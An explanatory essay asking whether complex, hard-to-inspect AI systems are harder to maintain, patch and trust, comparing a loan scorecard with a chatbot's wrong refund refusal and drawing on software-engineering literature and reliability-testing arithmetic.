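# Are complex, hard-to-inspect AI systems harder to maintain, patch and trust at scale?

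## What it means to maintain, repair and trust an AI system

Maintaining an AI system means updating it after release, diagnosing and repairing its faults, and checking the repairs. Engineers have long argued that simple, readable systems cost less to maintain than complicated ones and give people better reason to trust them. Most AI products in wide use are neither simple nor readable. A chatbot such as ChatGPT depends on a language model, a program whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers instead of rules that a person wrote. Its makers often adjust or replace that model while very large numbers of people are using it. Whether this makes such systems harder to maintain, patch and trust depends a good deal on what "harder" means. Tracing a single fault through two very different systems is a useful way to begin answering the question.

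### A wrong refusal, twice

Suppose a bank decides on small loans with a scorecard of ten rules. Each rule awards points for one fact about the applicant, and a clerk or a computer adds them up. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) includes a scorecard of this kind, in which a total above 210 leads to a loan. Its employment rule gives 37 points to a person without work, 31 for less than a year in work, 37 for one to four years, 42 for four to seven and 41 for longer. The bank uses those points. A self-employed carpenter who has worked for six years scores 207, so the bank turns her down.

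She complains, and a clerk checks her answers against the table. The form had a field for years with the current employer. She has no employer, so she was scored as "without work" and got 37 points instead of 42. The correction raises her total to 212. The repair is one added line saying that self-employed applicants should be scored on their years in business. The re-check also fits on a page, because the new line affects only self-employed applicants and changes their totals by −6, 0, +5 or +4. People in their first year of business drop from 37 points to 31, so those whose old total was between 211 and 216 now lose a loan they would have got under the old rule. The clerk can see this before the bank adopts the line, and can also find every past applicant who was misjudged under the old rule in the records.

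Lenders value this property. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, point out that a standard credit model's score is the sum of the variables' effects, so a lender can show how much each variable contributed to a refusal. But only editing by hand is this easy. If a bank instead recalculates its points from new data, all ten rules may change at once, and the results can be odd. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that the link between vaccination and flu risk in a simple linear model can be positive or negative, depending on which other facts about the patient the model includes.

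Suppose an online shop's assistant runs on a language model. The shop refunds faulty goods for 30 days, opened or not. A customer writes that the headphones she unpacked last week crackle, and the assistant replies that she can't have a refund because the box is open.

She first has to suspect that the answer is wrong and then find a person who can act on it. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to put such customers through to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A real dispute shows how long these two steps can take. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement fare after booking, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. He applied for the refund on 17 November and sent a screenshot of the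 chat on 5 February, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Three days later an employee admitted the "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. A year later the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02. The airline never disclosed what kind of chatbot it was, so the case is evidence about complaints and not about language models.

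The shop's engineers open the log of the headphones conversation, which shows what went in and what came out. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen common failures by where they arise: inside the model, in the instructions and text that reach it, or in the operating machinery around it. The shop's fault could have arisen in any of these places. Perhaps the system looked up an old policy page, or gave a standing instruction about opened goods more weight than the word "crackle". The model may have had the right page and misapplied it; Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that a chatbot can describe a policy correctly and still apply it wrongly to one customer. Or it may have had no page and invented an answer that sounded like policy, a failure that PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes.

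The engineers narrow this down by experiment. They paste in the correct page and rerun the conversation, then remove the suspect instruction and rerun it again. Most assistants pick their words partly at random, so the wrong refusal might appear in three runs out of ten, and the engineers have to repeat each trial. If the error persists with the correct page and without the suspect instruction, the cause lies in the learned numbers, where nobody can look up the refund rule.

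Suppose they add a sentence to the instructions saying that faulty goods qualify for a refund even when opened. The assistant now handles the original conversation correctly. The shop needs further tests to learn whether the assistant also grants refunds to people who opened a box and merely changed their minds, and how it behaves in Spanish or with a customer who never uses the word "faulty". No document lists everyone the change affects. The bank could find earlier victims by filtering on one field, but the shop has to search its transcripts for wrong refusals, however they were worded.

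### Weights, surrounding software and the places to put a fix

The learned numbers are the model's weights. In training, a computer shows the model a stretch of text, measures how badly it predicts the next piece, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand well-handled customer conversations. Engineers do not write a rule about refunds at either stage.

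Everything else in the product is surrounding software. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists prompts, safety policies, retrieval, memory, tools, monitoring and the people who operate the system as parts of a language model system. The prompt here means the standing instructions the software places before each conversation. Retrieval looks up text outside the model, such as the shop's policy pages, and adds it to the input. A filter checks the model's input or output and can block it. The shop's engineers can therefore put a fix in several places.

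| Place | What the engineers do about the headphones case | What the change can disturb |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Fine-tune the model on corrected refund conversations, or use knowledge editing, which alters what it outputs about one fact | Potentially any answer, since every answer depends on the weights |
| Prompt | Add a sentence about faulty goods | Every conversation that begins with the same prompt |
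| Retrieval | Delete the outdated policy page | Every question that drew on that page |
| Filter | Stop any refund refusal and hand the conversation to staff | Correct refusals, which now take up staff time too |
| Rollback | Return to last month's version | Whatever the newer version had improved |
| New model | Replace the model with a later one | Potentially everything |

Changing the prompt seems the easiest repair, since anyone who can write a sentence can do it, but it can still introduce errors that programmers will recognise. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a team that corrects a prompt in one file but misses the copy in another, so the product behaves inconsistently. A team can roll back a change without diagnosing the fault, as long as it knows the previous version worked. However, a company that rents its model from a supplier can return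 to an older model only while the supplier still offers it.

### Size, complexity, opacity and coupling

People often use "complex" for several properties that need separate names. Size is the number of lines of code, rules or weights in a system. Complexity is how many parts a system has and how many ways they affect one another. A table of ten thousand postage rates is large but not very complex, because no rate affects any other. Opacity is how hard it is to learn why a system behaves as it does by inspecting its insides. Coupling is how much a change or fault in one part forces changes or faults in others. For example, a new policy page may require a new prompt, which then trips a filter.

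A large system can be readable. Lipton distinguishes two ways a model may be transparent: a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, or each input, parameter and step makes sense on its own. A long program fails the first test but can still pass the second. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (2022) describes imitating a neural network with a tree of questions. Each question concerns one input, and each branch ends in a simple weighted sum, so every part stays understandable even in a large tree. However, Lipton adds that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

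Even a tiny network can be opaque. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with a single layer and 512 neurons, trained to add two numbers modulo 59, the way a clock adds hours modulo 12. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so a computer can check every one. Earlier researchers had explained most parts of such networks but treated the block of neurons in the middle as a black box. They knew what entered and left it, but not how it got from one to the other. Yip and colleagues worked out that the neurons jointly approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. It took several research papers to reach this explanation.

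Findings about one trained network may also not apply to the next. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that small changes to the training settings or starting weights could produce networks that add by quite different methods, even with the same training data. Yip and colleagues confirmed their own account on another 150 networks, so explanations sometimes transfer, but a maintenance team would have to check each time.

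Complexity and opacity can occur in different parts of an AI product. The software around the model may have many coupled parts that an engineer can read one by one, while the model's weights are opaque however tidy that code is. Lawrence, in *Interpretable Models*, calls the inability to maintain complex software "technical debt" and the inability to explain it "intellectual debt".

### Measures of "harder"

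Four quantities would make "harder" measurable. Time to diagnose is the time from the first report of a fault until someone finds its cause. Cost per fix covers staff hours and computing, including re-checking. Regressions per fix is the number of things that worked before a repair and fail after it. Researchers call a regression a "negative flip" when the old model answered a single input correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The fourth is the doubt left after checking, such as the highest rate of wrong refusals consistent with the test results.

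Published figures rarely match these definitions. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers took 72% longer on average to mitigate an incident in a generative AI service than in other cloud services (1.12 time units against 0.65; the company withheld the actual hours), and the gap appeared for every type of remedy. Opaque weights don't explain the whole gap. Of the AI services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and only 14.5% of the serious incidents involved bad output from a model or a malfunctioning filter; the rest involved slow or failing services and botched deployments. Mitigation also differs from repair. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but code changes resolved only 7.6%, because on-call engineers first try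 whatever will restore the service fastest.

Improving one measure can worsen another. Rollback is fast, for example, but it brings back the old version's faults. The number of regressions per fix depends on how thoroughly people test, since a prompt change that breaks none of 500 test conversations may break the 501st. Doubt depends on more than how opaque a system is. Someone who has run all 3,481 sums through the small network can be certain of its answers without knowing how it reaches them, but the shop can never test every possible conversation.

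### Trust that the evidence supports

Warranted trust is reliance that the evidence about a system justifies. The trust people place in a system may be higher or lower than that, and may have little to do with the system's quality. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If it doesn't change, it is caused by something other than the system's quality, perhaps an attractive interface. People can also rely on a system without trusting it, as *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) observes. A loan applicant, for example, may distrust credit scorecards but still have to accept their use to get a loan.

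Jacovi and colleagues trace warranted trust to two sources. People may see that a system's reasoning matches what they consider sound, or they may rely on evidence of its behaviour from tests, a track record or an expert. A bank's auditor can use both to judge the scorecard. The carpenter gains less from reading it, because someone with no idea what a good lending rule looks like cannot judge one, however short. Trust in the shop's assistant rests almost entirely on its behaviour, so the test conversations have to resemble the ones customers really have. Every update weakens that evidence somewhat, because the track record belongs to the previous version.

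Most customers see none of this. The tribunal in Moffatt's case found his reliance on the chatbot reasonable because he could not have known that one part of the airline's website was less accurate than another. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

### The comparison problem

The comparison so far has unfairly favoured the scorecard, which answers one question from ten facts on a form and could not have read the message about the headphones. A simple system that cannot do the task is not a fair baseline for a complicated one that can. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* describes the choice that shops face between rule-based chatbots and assistants built on language models. The rule-based chatbots steer customers through menus and are predictable, but they offer little more than a clickable list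 of common questions, while the assistants take open-ended ones. A count of faults per chatbot would favour the menu, because it passes every awkward case to staff. A better comparison would give both arrangements the same thousand customer requests and include the hours and mistakes of the staff who handle what the menu cannot. It should also include mixed designs, in which a language model reads the message and a few lines of ordinary code decide on the refund.

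In lending, both simple and hard-to-inspect models can do the job, but researchers disagree about how well each performs. Bücker and colleagues argue that banks lose predictive power by keeping to simple models. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) concludes, from data supplied by the American credit-scoring company FICO, that good performance did not seem to require a black box. If a readable model falls short, its owner can add rules until it catches up, but it may then be too long for a clerk to check by hand.

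## Design arguments for simplicity and the case against them

Decades before anyone built a language model, programmers were arguing about how much complexity a system could handle. Their case for simplicity came from access controls, compilers and other programs that people wrote line by line, so it does not automatically apply to trained models. Whether it applies depends largely on why each author valued simple designs. Some valued them because people can check them, others because people can change one part without changing the rest.

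### Designs that people can check

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight principles for designing the parts of a computer system that control who can read or change information. One of them, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. Saltzer and Schroeder considered this sound advice for any system, but particularly for security, because ordinary users won't notice a flaw that lets people reach files they have no right to see. They never try to reach those files. Finding the flaw requires reading the software line by line, which is practical only when there is little to read. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces the passage for students of computer security.

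Customers may complain if the online shop's assistant denies them a refund they are owed, but they probably won't if it gives them one they aren't owed. Saltzer and Schroeder's reasoning therefore applies most strongly to refunds granted by mistake, which can go unnoticed. Since nobody can read the refund rule in the model's weights, their reasoning favours leaving the final decision to a few lines of ordinary code.

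Two of the premises are empirical: that such flaws stay hidden in normal use, and that people find more of them in smaller designs. Saltzer and Schroeder relied on experience from penetration exercises, where people deliberately try to break in. In these exercises, users had got past the controls of many general-purpose systems. This showed that flaws were common, but not how their number grew with size or complexity.

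The computer scientist Tony Hoare drew a similar lesson from a project he had managed. In his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980), he described the software his team promised for the Elliott 503, a British computer of the 1960s. The plan included a filing system, two compilers and a scheme for moving programs in and out of main memory. Nobody had planned how to share out that memory, and the team's own software filled it. One of the compilers, when finished, processed two characters a second, compared with about a thousand for the version customers already had. The company abandoned the project after more than thirty man-years of work.

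A senior manager told Hoare that he had let his programmers do things that Hoare himself did not understand. Hoare then refused to approve any work he couldn't follow, and within a year the group had recovered. He concluded that a designer can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies", and that the first is far harder. The recovery is limited evidence for simplicity, because nobody can tell how much Hoare's own understanding contributed to it. The company also reduced the size of his teams, the team leaders visited customers to find out what they wanted, and Hoare turned down any request that would take over three months.

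### Changes that stay in one place

A large program may still be easy to check if people can check it in pieces. Hoare quotes an early talk in which Alan Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If whoever did the sum wrote down each column's total, the checker can verify the columns one at a time.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked how to divide a program into parts that people can change separately. His example was a program that prints an index of titles. Each title appears once for every word in it, rotated so that a different word comes first ("Art of War The", "War The Art of"), and the program sorts all the rotations alphabetically. The obvious design gives each processing step its own module, meaning a part that one programmer or team is responsible for. Parnas proposed that each module instead hide one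 design decision from the others. For example, only one module would depend on how the computer stores the lines of text. He listed five decisions that a programmer might later want to change.

| Decision to change | Modules affected if each does one step | Modules affected if each hides one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping every line in main memory | All | Line storage |
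| Packing four characters into each memory word | All | Line storage |
| Using an index of the rotated lines instead of storing them | Rotation, sorting, output | Rotation |
| Sorting the whole list in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

The counts follow from the designs and need no experiment to confirm them. Evidence is needed to show whether programmers correctly predict which decisions will change, and whether people can understand Parnas's version one module at a time. Parnas claimed they can, but called this his "subjective judgment". He also warned that his version would usually run more slowly unless programmers used special tools to build it.

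Parnas noticed that the two designs could compile to identical machine code and differ only in the version people read and edit. A neural network's weights are what the computer runs, and nobody edits them by hand. Its maintainers therefore need some other representation in which a change stays local, and it is not obvious that they have one.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that they usually don't. They borrowed the term "technical debt" for the maintenance work that people create later by taking a quicker route now. They used "entanglement" for the way a trained model mixes its inputs. If one input changes, retraining may alter the weights of all the others. A new setting or a different selection of training data may also alter the weights. The paper summed this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Even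 a model that is easy to inspect can be entangled, as the bank's ten-rule scorecard is whenever the bank recalculates all the points from new data.

They also described a "correction cascade". Suppose the shop's model for forecasting repair times gives laptops two days too few. Instead of retraining it, a team builds a small second model that adds two days for laptops. A year later somebody fixes the original, and the laptop forecasts are now two days too long. When several corrections are stacked up, improving any one model can make the whole system worse, so teams become reluctant to change any of them.

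"Undeclared consumers" are other systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. If the warehouse plans its staffing from repair forecasts it reads in a log, a change to the model can disrupt that staffing, and the model's engineers will not know to check. This coupling is in the surrounding software, and restricting access can prevent it.

Sculley and colleagues reported their experience but gave no measured costs, and they conceded that technical debt "does not provide a strict metric". They used the word "everything" to describe what may change, without saying how much does. One of their remedies also conflicts with Parnas's advice. They suggest ending a correction cascade by training the original model to make the corrections itself, which puts more decisions into a single part.

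### How forced changes add up

A short calculation shows why engineers worry about coupling. Suppose each change forces r further changes on average, and each of those forces r more. The expected total, including the original change, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r), provided r is below 1.

To see why, call the expected total S. The original change counts as one, and each of the r changes it forces starts a similar chain with the same expected total. So S = 1 + rS, which gives S = 1/(1 − r).

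| Average further changes forced by each change (r) | Expected total changes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

The total grows without limit as r approaches 1. When r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the expected work is infinite unless something outside the calculation stops it. Reducing r helps most when r is already high. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 saves five changes, while going from 0.5 to 0.4 saves a third of a change. The formula does not include the number of parts, so the table of ten thousand postage rates still has r = 0.

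The lengths of these chains also vary widely around the average. If the number of forced changes follows a Poisson distribution, a standard pattern for counts of independent events, then at r = 0.9 about 41% of changes force no others, and more than half force at most one. The average is still ten because a few chains are very long. A team could make several easy repairs in a row and wrongly conclude that its system is loosely coupled.

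The arithmetic is certain, but it rests on uncertain assumptions that r stays the same along the chain, that no two chains force the same change, and that somebody has to deal with every forced change. Real teams tolerate some faults, and a system with a limited number of parts may run out of things to change. The value of r has to be measured for each system.

It is also unclear what to count in a neural network. Counting altered weights would be useless, because retraining can alter billions of them without anyone doing extra work. It makes more sense to count regressions per fix, leaving out those that nobody needs to repair. If every ten fixes break nine other things that need repair, r is 0.9 and each original fault leads to ten repairs on average. If they break ten or more, the team cannot expect to finish and would do better to roll back the change or live with the original fault.

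### Connectedness and the pace of improvement

The calculation treats changes as a burden. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) studied a related question, how coupling affects the speed at which a technology improves. Researchers had often observed that the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage, typically 20%, each time total production doubles. McNerney and colleagues built a mathematical model, published in final form in 2011, to explain why some technologies improve faster than others.

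They describe a technology as n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects the cost of d components, counting itself. An attempt at improvement works as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all d components that it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

Improvement gets harder as d rises because the new costs must add up to less than the old ones. Suppose each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each component's cost has already fallen to 0.1. A component that affects only itself has a one in ten chance of improving at the next attempt. If a change affects three components, their new costs must total less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about one in 220.

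After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γd)),

where γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. With γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when d = 1, but eight times as many when d = 3. The value d = 3 also reproduces the typical 20% fall per doubling. The number of components does not affect this long-run rate, although having more of them lengthens the slow period at the start.

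Real components differ in how many others they affect. A component that is hard to improve directly may still get cheaper when somebody alters another component that influences it, so how fast it improves depends on the least-connected component that can change it. The slowest-improving component eventually limits how fast the whole technology improves. If there is only one such bottleneck, costs stay flat for long periods and then drop suddenly. Simplifying the rest of the design would not speed up long-run progress, which suggests that engineers should locate the coupling before they try to reduce it.

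The premise that people improve technologies by random trial and error is an empirical claim and often false, and McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better. Training a neural network is not random trial and error either, because the computer calculates which direction to adjust each weight. The closest parallel in AI development is a team that tries one training recipe after another and keeps a new one only if it raises the overall test score. Also, unlike r, the quantity d counts only the components that a change affects directly and ignores any chain of later changes.

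Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction on 27 areas of technology whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They had no diagrams of how each technology's components were connected, so they counted six patent keywords that tend to signal unwanted interactions. "Prevent", for instance, appears in a patent about stopping a capacitor's fluid from leaking onto neighbouring parts. Areas with fewer such words tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count (p = 0.002). This supports the prediction but leaves about two-thirds of the variation in improvement rates unexplained. The word counts are also an indirect measure of interactions, and inventors might describe more problems in a field that is difficult for other reasons.

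### Complexity that comes with the task

Engineers cannot always choose a less connected design. Basnet and Magee cite the engineer Daniel Whitney's argument that computer chips are easier to divide into independent parts than machines such as jet engines. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate one part from another. High-power machines produce side effects such as heat, and limits on weight and space often force one component to do several jobs.

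Fred Brooks, who had managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made a similar point about software in his essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986). He distinguished essential difficulties, which belong to the problem a program solves, from accidental ones, which come from programmers' tools and methods, such as a clumsy programming language. The shop's refund policy is an essential difficulty. If it treats faulty goods, opened boxes and sale items differently, every correct program has to do the same, and a simpler program that leaves out the distinctions will give some customers the wrong answer.

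Brooks calculated that removing every accidental difficulty could make programmers ten times as productive only if those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of their work. If they took up half, removing them all would only double productivity. The distinction between accidental and essential difficulties is conceptual, but the share of work each takes up is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one program to another. Hoare agreed that programmers cannot avoid complexity, but he objected to programming languages that added more of it.

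The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave a more abstract argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called the number of distinguishable states or actions available to something its "variety". Suppose a regulator tries to keep an outcome steady while disturbances push it around, and that no single response deals with two different disturbances in the same way. Then

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

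Suppose customers bring a shop's chatbot twelve kinds of problem that each need a different answer. If the chatbot has only four answers, it will produce at least three different outcomes, but the shop wants only one, a correctly handled complaint. To achieve that every time, the chatbot needs twelve answers. Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. It helps explain why menu-based chatbots pass so many cases to staff, who use their judgement to supply the missing answers.

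Ashby's law is a theorem, so the empirical question is how many different responses a task needs. The law sets a minimum number of responses but no minimum number of parts. One line of ordinary code can add any two numbers modulo 59 and give all 59 possible answers, while the trained network that Yip and colleagues studied used 512 neurons for the same job. Ashby's argument therefore shows that a regulator may need many different responses, but not that it has to be opaque, or even complicated, when somebody knows a compact rule.

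### Retraining instead of rewriting rules

No programmer has written a short rule for many tasks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built his essay *Software 2.0* (2017) around such tasks. In ordinary programming, a person writes source code and a computer translates it into a form it can run. Karpathy proposed that a neural network's training examples and general layout are its real source code, which training translates into weights. When the network fails on a rare case, its maintainers add correctly labelled examples of that case and train it again, instead of writing another exception and working out how it interacts with thousands of existing ones. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) quotes his prediction that many future programmers "do not maintain complex software repositories" and instead collect, clean and label data.

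This is one answer to the problem Parnas raised about representations. Maintainers can read and edit a training example even if they cannot read the weights. However, training on the edited example may change any of the assistant's answers, including those unrelated to the example.

Karpathy regarded some of this coupling as an advantage. If two networks work together, a computer can train them jointly so that each adapts to the other. Training then makes many of the forced changes in the earlier calculation automatically, and people only have to deal with the ones it gets wrong. How many it gets wrong is an empirical question, and depends heavily on whether the training examples cover the behaviour that maintainers want to keep, because nothing in training works to preserve a behaviour that none of the examples reflect.

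Networks are also simple in one respect. *Software 2.0* points out that a typical network consists mostly of two operations, matrix multiplication and replacing negative numbers with zero. The network uses the same amount of time and memory for every input, so its maintainers don't have to look for infinite loops or memory leaks. These properties make the service easier to keep running, but they don't help explain why the assistant refused a refund.

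Most of the essay's evidence concerns performance. Neural networks had overtaken hand-written methods in speech recognition, image recognition and Go, and in one experiment a learned replacement for a database component ran up to 70% faster than the standard component. The essay gives no figures for the cost of upkeep. Karpathy also acknowledged that networks can fail silently, for example by adopting biases from their training data, and that people may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. He expected the approach to spread where people can test results repeatedly and cheaply but cannot easily design the procedure by hand. A ten-rule loan scorecard does not meet the second condition, because people can easily write the rules themselves.

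In both accounts, machine-learning systems still need ordinary code. Karpathy expected some programmers to go on maintaining the code that trains the networks, and Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest mainly connecting it to everything else. Prompts have since added more hand-written text. In a later talk, summarised in *Karpathy* (Trencseni, 2025), Karpathy described a language model's prompt as its source code. A maintenance team can read a prompt as easily as the bank's clerk reads the scorecard, but it cannot tell from reading alone how the model will respond.

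### One fix for every user

Millions of people may use the same model, so the cost of repairing it is spread across them. If a supplier spends $200,000 correcting a fault in a model that serves 20 million people, the correction costs one cent per person. If 10,000 shops each ran their own software and the same repair cost each shop $500, repairing all of it would cost $5 million, and some shops would never do it. A shared model that is hard to inspect could therefore cost much more to repair than any one shop's software and still cost less than repairing every shop's software.

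A mistake in a central update reaches every user, just as a fix does. If a fix brings each user an average benefit b and has a probability p of causing each user a harm h, its expected value for N users is N(b − ph), minus the cost of making it. Increasing N multiplies benefit and harm equally, so having more users alone cannot turn a bad change into a good one. It does make testing more worthwhile, because a test that costs the same regardless of the number of users prevents more harm when there are more of them.

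Sharing a system also makes failures happen together. If 1,000 shops have separate assistants, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month, about ten fail each month, and the staff at those shops can probably cope. If all the shops share one assistant with the same 1% chance, usually none fail, but about once in eight years they all fail at once. The average is still ten a month, but the second arrangement would be much worse for shops that share a pool of temporary staff, because no pool is big enough to cover all 1,000 at once. Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of "least common mechanism" advises designers to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on. Following it reduces the savings from a central fix.

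Suppliers can limit the damage by giving a new version to a small share of users first, but this works only for faults that show up quickly. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it. A full release with 100 million conversations would then produce about a thousand cases. The larger volume also makes a rare fault easier to discover after release, provided customers recognise it and somebody collects their reports.

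Even a correct fix can harm people who have adapted to the fault. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated input. If the input's owners correct it without notice, the model starts making errors. A supplier with more customers is likely to disturb more of these adaptations, and it has no list of them. Readable code does not rule out rapid central failure. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

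### What would decide between them

Several of these arguments fit into one rough expression for the cost of upkeep:

number of original faults × cost per fix ÷ (1 − r),

where r is the number of further repairs that each fix makes necessary. Suppose a readable system has ten faults a year, each fix costs one unit, and r is 0.1. Its upkeep costs about 11 units. An opaque system that does the same job has one fault a year, and each fix costs three units. If r is 0.6, its upkeep costs 7.5 units and it is cheaper to maintain. If r is 0.8, it costs 15 units and the readable system wins. They break even at r = 0.73.

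These inputs are invented, and the real values would all have to be measured. Karpathy's argument depends mainly on the opaque system having fewer faults, while the argument from entanglement depends on r being high. Brooks and Ashby raise the more basic question of whether a readable system can do the same job. The expression also leaves out the faults that led Saltzer and Schroeder to recommend simplicity, because a team spends nothing on repairing a flaw nobody has noticed.

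## How far testing can replace inspection

Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designs that people could read, because ordinary use does not reveal every flaw. When nobody can read a model's weights, people have to find most flaws by testing. Testers give the system many inputs, judge the outputs, and infer how it will behave on inputs they haven't tried. A failure proves that a fault exists, but a run with no failures is harder to interpret.

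### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the shop's assistant fails in a fraction p of conversations, and the shop tests it on n conversations drawn independently and at random from real ones. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

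When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so they treat 3/n as a 95% upper bound. Drug-safety staff apply the same rule to side effects that no trial patient suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

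After 3,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion requests. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show this.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
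| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The formula doesn't depend on the system's size, complexity or opacity, so it works equally well for a ten-rule scorecard and a model with billions of weights. This is the best argument for letting tests replace inspection. If the shop can tolerate one wrong answer in 1,000, one person can judge enough conversations in 50 hours, spending a minute on each.

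Stricter targets require many more tests. A bound of one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, or about 30 years of full-time work at the same pace. A computer could judge the answers faster, but it would miss some failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no reported harms to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If the computer notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

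### Systems that must almost never fail

Some software has to meet far stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

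Repairing faults as tests reveal them does not shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. Assuming that the trend would continue, they calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because each successive bug causes failures less often.

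Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure and about a one in a million chance of running another billion. An observer who wants to be more confident needs other evidence, such as a simple design or a long record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was ever strong enough for complex software.

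Both papers were about programs that people could read line by line, so readable code alone does not establish reliability at this level. Large models do lack one source of extra evidence, though, because nobody can examine their weights and argue that they are too simple to hide a fault.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that engineers should avoid designs whose safety depends on software being this reliable. They cited British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide the remaining protection. Butler and Finelli disliked both of the options they saw, which were to relax the requirement to a level that tests can confirm or to stop expecting experiments to confirm it.

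Most AI products have looser reliability targets than aircraft, and some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that 16 days of testing could in theory show that a system handling one input a month meets the aircraft target, if each test took a tenth of a second.

### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

The rule of three works only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 2% of the shop's customers write in Spanish and the 3,000 test conversations are all in English. The assistant could pass every test and still fail every Spanish speaker, and its true failure rate would then be at least 2%, twenty times the calculated bound. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even an ordinary program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that it will hold a normal load, but software fails on particular combinations of events,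 so passing a hard test does not guarantee success on an easier one. Attackers make test results an even weaker guide to real use, because they search for an input that causes a failure and then repeat it.

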